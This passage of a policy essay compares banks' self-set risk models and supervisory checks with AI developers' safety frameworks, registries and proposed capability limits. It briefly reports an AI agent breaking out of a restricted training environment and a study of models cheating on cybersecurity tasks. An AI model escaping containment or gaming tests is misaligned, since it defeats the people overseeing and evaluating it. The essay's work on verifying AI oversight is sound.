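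Evidence from the United States is similar. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared 15 banks' estimates of borrowers' chances of default on large loans that several banks had made jointly. They measured each bank's estimate against the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

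Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. Across whole loan portfolios, their risk estimates were up to one percentage point lower than those of banks with more capital, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%. The bias was greater for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up a larger part of the bank's portfolio.

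To test whether weak banks are simply more optimistic, Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time. They found that a bank's estimates became relatively lower when its capital ratio fell, which a fixed optimistic outlook would not explain. Their method can't show which estimates were right, because the middle of several biased estimates may be biased too. The German study partly fills this gap by comparing estimates with actual defaults.

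### A limit on what models can save

In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international standard, agreed on an *output floor*. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights.

Suppose three banks each have €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights and need capital equal to 10% of whichever total counts:

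| Bank | Total from its own models | Total that counts | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €60 billion | €72.5 billion | €7.25 billion |
| B | €75 billion | €75 billion | €7.5 billion |
| C | €90 billion | €90 billion | €9 billion |

Without the floor, bank A would need only €6 billion. With it, bank A needs another €1.25 billion and no longer gains anything by making its estimates more optimistic. The floor doesn't affect banks B and C. Bank C could still reduce its requirement by €1.75 billion by lowering its estimates until it reached the floor.

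Because the floor applies to the total, a bank can be very optimistic about some of its loans. Bank B's models might value its mortgages at €20 billion instead of the standard €40 billion, and its business loans at €55 billion instead of €60 billion. The bank would still pass the floor even though its models had halved the requirement for mortgages.

The floor also weakens the incentive to be prudent. Suppose bank A replaces some safe business loans with risky ones that have the same standard weight, and its own models put the new total at €66 billion. That is still below €72.5 billion, so bank A needs no more capital despite the added risk. Banks' own models were meant to solve this problem. The floor also does not affect deductions, which are subtracted from the capital in the numerator of the ratio. A second exercise like the one in 2011 could produce the same results with the floor in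 place.

The European Union introduced the floor at 50% in January 2025, raised it to 55% for 2026, and will raise it to 72.5% in 2030. The EU has also softened the floor until the end of 2032. When calculating it, a bank may give a company without a credit rating a weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates the company's chance of default at no more than 0.5%. The bank makes that estimate with its own model, so the floor still depends partly on the models it is meant to limit.

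The United Kingdom will introduce the floor on 1 January 2027 and, like the EU, plans to reach the full 72.5% in 2030.

The United States already had a stricter limit. Under a 2010 law, large banks must meet the minimum ratios using standard weights as well as any ratios based on their own models, which works like a floor of 100%. In 2023 American regulators proposed adding the international floor and stopping large banks from using their own models for credit risk. Banks objected strongly, and regulators began to rewrite the proposal. Only Congress can remove the 2010 limit, because it is in a statute.

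### Why AI is harder to check

The banking evidence applies most directly where AI companies estimate their own risks. German supervisors approved each model, demanded years of data and required annual checks, yet the banks' risk estimates were too low. If an AI registry let developers design and grade their own misuse tests, the results would probably be at least as biased, because the registry would have less experience and weaker evidence for challenging them.

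Bank supervisors can eventually discover the bias because borrowers default often enough to test a bank's estimates. If a bank has 10,000 loans and puts each loan's yearly chance of default at 0.38%, it should see about 38 defaults a year. If 76 borrowers default, the model is probably wrong, or the economy has got much worse. Supervisors may need several years to tell which.

Catastrophes are too rare for an AI regulator to learn much from counting them. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 99.9% under the developer's estimate and 99% under the true figure. A regulator could therefore tell very little from a decade without a disaster about whether the estimate was honest. Near misses would provide more data, but only if developers reported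 them and regulators knew how often a near miss becomes a disaster.

Researchers could also check what banks believed by looking at the interest rates they charged. A bank usually charges more when it thinks a borrower is risky, whatever it tells its supervisor. AI developers do not charge customers for the chance of a catastrophe, because most of the loss would fall on other people. Insurance premiums might one day provide a similar signal, but insurers would face the same shortage of data.

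Banks also measure their risks in money, so a regulator can add up mortgages and business loans and compare the total with one calculated by a standard method. Nobody has a common unit for the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen and the risk that it escapes its developer's control, so a regulator can't set a single minimum at 72.5% of a developer's total risk. It has to set a separate minimum for each danger it can test.

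A limit like this could work for a single test. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 2% of prompts in the standard misuse test and on 0.8% in a test that its developer designed. Under a rule like the output floor, the developer's result could not count as less than 72.5% of the standard result, or 1.45%. A registry with a 1% cap would reject the model, although it would have passed on the developer's test alone. The rule would limit how much a developer could gain from an easy test. But the tests would still measure only how often a model answers dangerous prompts, and nobody knows how many of those answers it takes to cause a disaster.

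## AI developers that set their own risk thresholds

The largest AI developers already make the same kind of choice as the invented registries. Each publishes a safety framework that describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. California's SB 53 requires these documents and the EU's code of practice asks for them, but both let the companies set most of the thresholds.

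### What a company decides in its framework

A company first chooses which dangers to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For each danger, the company then sets thresholds, usually by describing an ability that would require stronger protection. OpenAI has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning more help than they could have got from the tools available in 2021.

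Nobody can directly test whether a model could help novices make weapons without letting novices make them, so companies use substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. It then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and makes a "holistic judgment". It says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

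The company also chooses which safeguards apply once a model reaches a threshold. For the risk of biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists filters that block dangerous requests, checks on researchers who want unfiltered access, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. Changes to the company's risk policy need the board's approval, and the board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the company's risk framework, and a board committee receives the important ones "for oversight".

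Most thresholds are descriptions, so much of their strictness depends on the tests. Suppose novices solve 30% of a set of laboratory problems unaided and 50% with a model's help. A company that had set the line for "meaningful" help at 45% would add safeguards, but one that had set it at 60% would not, even if their frameworks had identical wording.

### What the law decides

Under SB 53, the catastrophes that a framework must address include a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's framework mentions the deaths and the damage but not the serious injuries. The full legal definition still applies to the company.

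Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe their thresholds, but the law doesn't set how strict these should be. A company could comply with a threshold that no model would reach for years. It can also change the threshold if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

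*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the California law also provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state's attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. An early version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators replaced that power with an annual report to the legislature that recommends changes.

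The safety chapter of the EU code limits companies more. It lists the same four dangers as OpenAI's framework and calls for companies to look for others. A company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, allow a safety margin, and hold back a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria. It must also send its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and usually bring in outside evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A regulator can therefore challenge a lax threshold, although there is no official number to compare it with.

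The EU code names specific dangers, and this seems to have affected OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's April 2025 framework no longer required tests for disinformation. Its 2026 framework covers harmful manipulation, presumably because the EU code does. But OpenAI calls its approach to this danger "exploratory" and has not yet set risk tiers or a threshold for it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, AI developers would still choose their own risk thresholds, but a Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for their frameworks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each framework would have to cover thresholds, protection against theft, responses to incidents, and decisions about release and internal use.

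For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because its expected damage is $100 billion. This is an unusual minimum standard because the risk it allows rises with the model's benefits, so a model twice as useful could be twice as dangerous and still pass.

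The bill's firmest limit is the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

| Decision | SB 53 | EU code | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Law | Code, plus any others the company finds | Law |
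| Thresholds | Company | Company, but they must be measurable | Company, within federal requirements for the framework |
| Tests | Company | Company, usually with outside evaluators | Company; a verifier assesses the largest developers |
| Safeguards | Company | Company, subject to challenge by the Commission | Company; a verifier assesses the largest developers |
| Power to stop a release | None | Commission | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |

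California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, but it sets no minimum safety standard. The EU's AI Act sets one in principle by requiring developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, but how strict it is depends on how the European Commission uses its powers. The FRONTIER Act would add a minimum standard for emergencies, but by the time an emergency arises, a developer may already have trained the model and started using it internally.

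A duty to comply can also discourage companies from making ambitious promises, because they could violate the law by breaking them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic separate their legal documents from their broader policies. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, remains the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explains how it meets legal requirements. Anthropic also covers legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. This separation is practical because legal definitions differ between jurisdictions, but it may leave some of the most ambitious promises outside the framework that California can enforce.

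### Biological weapons in four frameworks

Four companies describe roughly the same danger in quite different ways. The table gives the first biological weapons threshold at which each framework calls for stronger protection, except for xAI's, where it gives the limit for releasing a model.

| Framework | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
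| OpenAI, May 2026 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| xAI, August 2025 | Anyone who asks | Get answers to at least 1 in 20 restricted questions |

None of these thresholds is clearly the strictest. A model that could teach a chemistry graduate to make a nerve agent, but not to spread it, would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Anthropic's. The reverse might be true of a model that helped someone steal a dangerous pathogen and release it.

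xAI's number resembles the misuse cap in the running example. At 5% it looks much laxer than the 2% floor, but the two percentages refer to different questions, so they can't be compared. It also measures something different from the other three thresholds. They describe what a model could do without safeguards, while xAI's limit applies to what the model does with its safeguards on. A company could meet that limit with a very dangerous model and good filters.

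A threshold's baseline may matter more than its wording. Suppose novices can complete 10% of the steps in making a weapon with the tools of 2021, each new generation of models adds 8 percentage points, and a company counts 15 points as meaningful help. The second generation crosses the threshold if it is compared with the 2021 tools, because the gain is 16 points, but no generation crosses it if each is compared with the best model already on the market, because each adds only 8. OpenAI prevents this by using a fixed date. Anthropic does something similar for its higher threshold on novel weapons by comparing a model with the best AI of 2023.

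SB 53 also prevents developers from discounting harmful information because another AI model already provides it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. By contrast, Meta's first framework, from February 2025, reserved its most severe category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release could take a Meta model out of that category without any change to the model.

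### Clauses about rivals

Some companies say they may relax their safeguards if a competitor is careless. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The legal framework that OpenAI published a year later has no such clause.

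Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, already allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, the company went further and said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The main rule remained strict. Under the earlier version of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or had the required safeguards in place.

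In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. The news site Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The current version, from July, sets out what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says in it that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

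Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own commitments on models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, with security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, apply them to more uses, and advise policymakers.

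Anthropic may also defend a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already create. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

Other promises commit Anthropic to more caution. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed them and delay its own models until it can. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make such a case itself. These promises are better than an unconditional right to follow the laxest rival, but they require strong evidence about other companies' private work, and a single secretive competitor could stop the first promise from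 ever applying.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. It said the company's adoption of its own protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

### Race, deterrent or disclosure

A race to the laxest setting would leave these companies with weaker safeguards than they would choose together. Anthropic comes close to saying that its safeguards are weaker in this way, since it sets out one set of measures that it will take alone and another that it wants everyone to take. It is less clear that companies are loosening their safeguards in response to one another. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It loosened its promises in anticipation of what rivals might do, and its doing so could still lead those rivals to loosen theirs.

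OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it. Suppose two companies have strictness scores of 8 and 7, and a newcomer with a score of 2 releases a dangerous model. Both companies could drop to 3 and still be stricter than the newcomer.

The condition about overall risk is a better safeguard, but it is hard to apply one company at a time. Suppose the newcomer's model creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and five other companies each calculate that relaxing their own safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points. Each might consider its addition too small to matter, but together they would double the risk. The calculation is also wrong if the established company's model is more capable than the newcomer's, because attackers would gain something they could not get from the newcomer.

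A threat to match any weakening of a rival's safeguards could in theory deter the rival, because a company that weakens its safeguards to release a model sooner gains less if everyone else immediately does the same. But the threat works only on companies that would mind being matched, and a newcomer with no safety reputation to lose might not. OpenAI's conditions also make the threat rather mild, since a rival could reasonably expect OpenAI to spend weeks confirming the change and then weaken its own safeguards only part of the way.

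Clauses that require a company to announce any relaxation of its standards, or to get its board's approval for it, are useful to legislators as disclosure, but they do not make the models any safer. Companies under commercial pressure could race in secret by weakening their tests while leaving their published thresholds unchanged. A company bound by such a clause would find an open change easier to defend than a secret one.

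Other changes since 2025 have loosened some requirements and tightened others. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model to which it applied its stronger protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. Its stated reason was that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just before it has to meet it. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened its oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it replaced the requirement that all staff with regular clearance see fully unredacted risk reports with a minimum of 200 employees, but also required itself to disclose when it removes material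 from the public version.

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. It considers the threshold crossed if AI takes over the work of all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress reaches double its usual rate and AI is plausibly a major cause. If progress is normally equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help and AI restored it to ninefold, even though AI has doubled the rate. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which is absent in this case. That is a sensible reason, but the clarification also allows AI to do more of the research before extra safeguards apply.

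In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of this threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Whether companies should write the rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends flexible frameworks, provided that outsiders can check them. It describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know their models best, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the results, and public bodies check what they disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had outlined this "trust but verify" approach before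 the law passed.

The repeated changes to Anthropic's research threshold support part of this case. A legislature that had written the first version, from October 2024, into law would probably still be enforcing it. Ziosi and colleagues also regard SB 53 as only a first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

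Critics say companies should not set their own safety rules at all. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for rules that "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They argue that neither the public nor legislators can tell whether companies keep even their own commitments, and that when disclosure is voluntary, each company decides how much to reveal.

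The two sides agree that outsiders should check companies' work but disagree about what standard to check it against. An audit that finds a company followed its own framework doesn't show that the framework's thresholds were safe. Anthropic's yearly outside review has this limit, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. German banks understated their risks even though a common formula turned their estimates into capital requirements, and AI developers have no common formula.

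Verification may be difficult whether developers or governments set the thresholds. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A government that set its own thresholds would rely on the same immature tests as developers do, and probably on many of the same experts.

As a compromise, the government could set a minimum standard where the companies already roughly agree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all call for stronger protection once a model significantly helps people with modest skills or resources to develop biological or chemical weapons. A law could require this of every large developer, fix the date of the baseline against which that help is measured, and leave newer dangers such as automated research to the companies for now. Developers would lose little useful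 flexibility, and the law would also cover new companies that had made no such commitment.

### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of common standard, which would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for these limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

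Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that don't.

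OpenAI's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It measures how well a model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then:

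loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to 1 in 6, the loss falls to 1.79 and the perplexity to 6. Better models have lower loss and perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has some advantages over the FRONTIER Act's measure, which is the computing power used to train a model. Developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who considers perplexity a much better guide for that reason, though not necessarily the right one. Perplexity is also easy to check, because an auditor with access to the model could run it on a secret text and calculate the result without having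 to judge whether an answer about pathogens was dangerous.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

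Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks such as writing working code. Loss measures only the results of the first stage. A company could stop that stage just before the model's loss reached the limit, then make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning. It could also train less on the kind of text used to measure loss, so that the model scored worse without being much less useful. Keeping the test text secret would make it harder to lower the score this way, but would not affect what a company could do with reinforcement learning.

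A limit on loss alone would therefore probably shift competition to reinforcement learning, much as a fixed misuse cap can shift it to the tests. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this by having companies base their limits on loss "and other measurements". If those included tests of the finished model, the limit would be harder to evade but would lose much of the simplicity that makes perplexity attractive.

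### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agreed on such limits might break American antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

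Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and companies may generally lobby the government together for regulation. A signed commitment not to exceed a certain level of capability would carry much more antitrust risk, and a safety rationale would not necessarily excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was unreasonable.

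The legal risk encourages companies to adopt limits separately, as Kaplan says they would under Pachocki's plan. But each company could then abandon its limit on its own, so the plan would do little to reassure a cautious company that its rivals would hold back too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to compare their tests or agree on how to measure loss. A binding limit would be safer as a law, because companies could comply without agreeing with one another.

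## Telling a concealed race from legitimate local difference

A registry that tests leniently may be competing for developers, or it may have a good local reason. A departure from common practice is a *legitimate difference* if local conditions or an openly chosen tolerance for risk can explain it, and if its harm stays with the people who chose it. A small agency's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents meets this definition if the delay endangers only its own residents. So does a registry's decision to ignore dangerous answers already printed in textbooks, because this adds almost no harm for anyone.

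Some departures don't meet the definition of legitimate local difference even though they aren't part of a race. A 2% misuse cap that voters openly choose still endangers people abroad, and that danger may justify a tighter limit even if the registry never looked at a rival's settings.

Officials rarely admit to loosening a rule to win business, so outsiders need indirect evidence. They can check whether settings cluster at the limit, whether registries respond to each other's changes, whether developers move to lenient registries, and how different developers' models do on a common test.

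### Clustering at the limit

If most registries choose the laxest cap allowed, some of them would probably choose a laxer one if they could. A list of published settings is enough to check this, but settings from before the limit existed make the check much more informative.

A cluster of registries at the minimum doesn't show why they want to be lax. A European rule on mortgages illustrates this. Banks estimate what share of a loan they would lose if the borrower defaulted, and when they use these estimates to calculate their required capital, the average for mortgages can't be below 10%. EBA (2026), a report by the European Banking Authority, compares these estimates with the ones banks make for their accounts, which have no such minimum. Many banks' accounting estimates were below 10%, and the median was about half the regulatory figure. Part of the gap is because the accounting estimates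 don't include an allowance for recessions. But a house usually covers most of the debt, so many of the banks at the minimum may honestly expect to lose less than 10%.

Researchers can learn more when a limit changes. Starting in 2025, new EU rules lower the minimum for banks' mortgage loss estimates to 5%. If the estimates also fall, the old minimum was keeping them higher, and actual losses will eventually show whether the lower estimates are right. Researchers could also watch AI registries for shifts after a change in the floor, but they would have no record of disasters to check the new caps against.

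Test scores can cluster too, as the auditors' readings in Gujarat did just below the pollution limit. If the limit is 1% and an AI registry reports many models with 9 or 10 dangerous answers out of 1,000 but hardly any with 11 or 12, its testers may be overlooking a few dangerous answers. Developers could also produce this cluster honestly by retraining each failing model until it passes. Retesting at a second laboratory can help distinguish the two, because retrained models should score close to 1% again, while models that passed because testers were lenient should score higher.

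### Loosening after a rival does

Registries in a race react to each other, so the order in which they loosen oversight is more direct evidence of a race than a cluster of lenient registries is. Researchers would need dated records of each registry's exemptions, staffing and test conditions, since the published caps may never change.

Bank supervisors provide an ambiguous example. To set the capital a bank needs for its trading investments, they multiply the bank's own estimate of its possible losses by at least 3. In a comparison of large banks in 2012, the multipliers ranged from 3 to 5.5. A year later, the highest was 4.5, according to the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee. Strict supervisors may have lowered their multipliers to match lenient ones. But the second comparison covered a different group of banks. Better models would also lower the highest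 multipliers, because supervisors raise the multiplier when a bank's model has underestimated its losses. Outsiders would struggle to check which explanation is right, because supervisors typically did not disclose such decisions about individual banks, as the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) notes.

Even when the dates of changes are reliable, a registry that follows a rival may have learned from it. Comparing registries that share developers with registries that don't can help separate learning from competition. If a registry relaxes its testing, and only the registries that could lose developers to it do the same, competition is the likelier explanation. New York's emissions stations allowed this kind of comparison because some had no customers to lose. The comparison can mislead if the registries list different kinds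 of model, since evidence about chatbots may be irrelevant to a registry for medical software.

### Developers that move to lenient registries

If a registry is winning business by being lenient, it should attract developers whose models failed elsewhere. To check this, researchers need a record of every application, including withdrawn ones. Suppose 30 models fail at one registry and 12 of them then pass unchanged at another. If only 2 of 30 models that passed comfortably at the first registry also move to the second, developers are moving because their models failed.

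Developers may still have innocent reasons for switching registries. The first registry might have graded their models wrongly or be slow to hear appeals. The second may also have been lenient for years without trying to attract anyone.

The opposite mistake is easier to make. A low number of applications to switch registries is weak evidence that registries aren't competing, because the threat of developers moving is enough to make them loosen their standards. When two registries loosen in step, neither gives developers much reason to leave, so a race can finish with hardly any movement.

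A simple comparison of verifiers' pass rates can also mislead, because careful developers may choose strict verifiers and then pass more often. Randomly assigning developers to verifiers would largely remove this problem by giving each verifier a similar mix of clients.

### The same portfolio for every bank

Giving everyone the same test case avoids much of this guesswork. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has asked banks to calculate the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios. Because every bank assesses the same investments or borrowers, any difference in the results has to come from the banks' models, their supervisors' decisions or mistakes in the data.

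Fifteen international banks took part in the first exercise, on trading investments. For a diversified portfolio, the Basel Committee attributed about a quarter of the variation in results to the supervisors' multipliers and much of the rest to a few modelling choices.

Another exercise, reported in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), compared how 32 banks assessed the risk of loans to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could have moved an outlier's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although most banks fell within a narrower range. The banks may have disagreed because these borrowers rarely default, which leaves little data for estimating risk.

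The second trading exercise produced a wider spread. Seventeen banks calculated the capital requirement for a portfolio that combined all the simple and complex investments in the exercise, and their results ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. The BIS reports that the range stayed the same when supervisors' multipliers were all set to 3, so this time it came almost entirely from the banks' own models. When supervisors recalculated one measure of risk using the same assumptions for every bank, such as the length of the data period, the variation fell by about a third.

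These results don't show that the bank at €6.3 million cheated, because the international standard allowed a wide range of methods. The exercise shows how much discretion those methods left banks, but not how much of it they used on their real investments. For one complex type of investment, a regulatory minimum determined the result in only 4 of 68 test cases, yet four of the ten banks said it was binding on their actual holdings. That minimum also varied widely between banks because it depended partly on their own risk estimates. The output floor avoids this weakness when it relies on standard weights.

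Many differences have good explanations. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), which covered household and small-business lending, attributed part of the variation to local circumstances. The European Banking Authority (EBA) now compares banks every year. Its latest exercise on trading models covered 43 banks in 13 countries, and supervisors considered most of the deviations justified (EBA, 2026).

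The EBA also found that banks' estimates of the chance of default became more alike for several types of loan between 2015 and 2024. Better models could explain this, but Plosser and Santos warn that banks may respond to such comparisons by reporting what they expect other banks to report. If every bank moved towards the same low estimate, the spread would shrink even though the loans were just as risky as before.

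### Giving every registry the same model

AI regulators could copy the exercise by sending one model to every registry and verifier. Bank regulators don't know the right answer for a hypothetical portfolio, but AI regulators could, because a laboratory could alter the model to give dangerous help on 30 of the 1,000 prompts. If two verifiers then report rates near 3% and another reports 0.8%, the third has an easier test, worse graders or a reason to be lenient.

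The testers should not know which model is the official sample, because a verifier that recognises it will check it with unusual care. A cooperating developer would therefore have to submit it as an ordinary application. The laboratory would also need several such models, because a verifier might be good at finding chemical risks but poor at finding biological ones.

Verifiers may also agree on rankings, as the banks did. They might agree that one model is more dangerous than another but disagree about whether either meets a 1% cap. In that case, a regulator could trust their rankings and set the cap using a single official test.

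### Re-testing one model from each registry

Sending every tester the same model makes it possible to compare the testers. A central laboratory can also compare the models that testers have already approved, much as port inspectors check ships regardless of the flag they fly.

In a hypothetical case, three registries all publish a 1% cap. The laboratory runs 1,000 trials on one approved model from each and counts 11, 10 and 38 dangerous answers. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would average 10, but the count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1.

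| Registry | Failures in 1,000 trials | Chance of at least this many at a true rate of 1% | Plausible true rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 42% | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| B | 10 | 54% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| C | 38 | Less than 1 in 100 billion | 2.7% to 5.2% |

Registry A's model is over the cap, but a model exactly at the cap would do at least as badly 42% of the time. Registry C's result is almost nine standard deviations above 10, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

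The first two results don't show that registries A and B kept within the limit, because a model with a true rate of 1.8% could plausibly have produced either. Smaller breaches take more trials to detect. To detect a model with a true rate of 1.2% four times out of five, while wrongly flagging a model at exactly 1% only one time in twenty, the laboratory would need about 16,000 trials.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose instead the prompts come in groups of ten near-identical questions, and a model gives dangerous help on all ten or none. The 1,000 prompts then amount to only 100 independent trials, and registry C's 38 failures to about four failed groups. A model at the cap would fail four or more groups about 2% of the time, which is still suspicious but far more likely than the 1 in 100 billion calculated for independent prompts.

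If the 3.8% rate is real, registry C may still have done nothing wrong. The developer may have updated the model after approval, or users may have discovered a new way around its safeguards. The laboratory and the registry may also have given the model different instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment on 22 models in which stricter instructions reduced the rate of cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, about the same proportional drop as from 38 failures to 10. Luck in the registry's test is a much worse explanation, since a model with a true failure rate of 3.8% would fail 10 or fewer times in only about one of every 20 million such tests.

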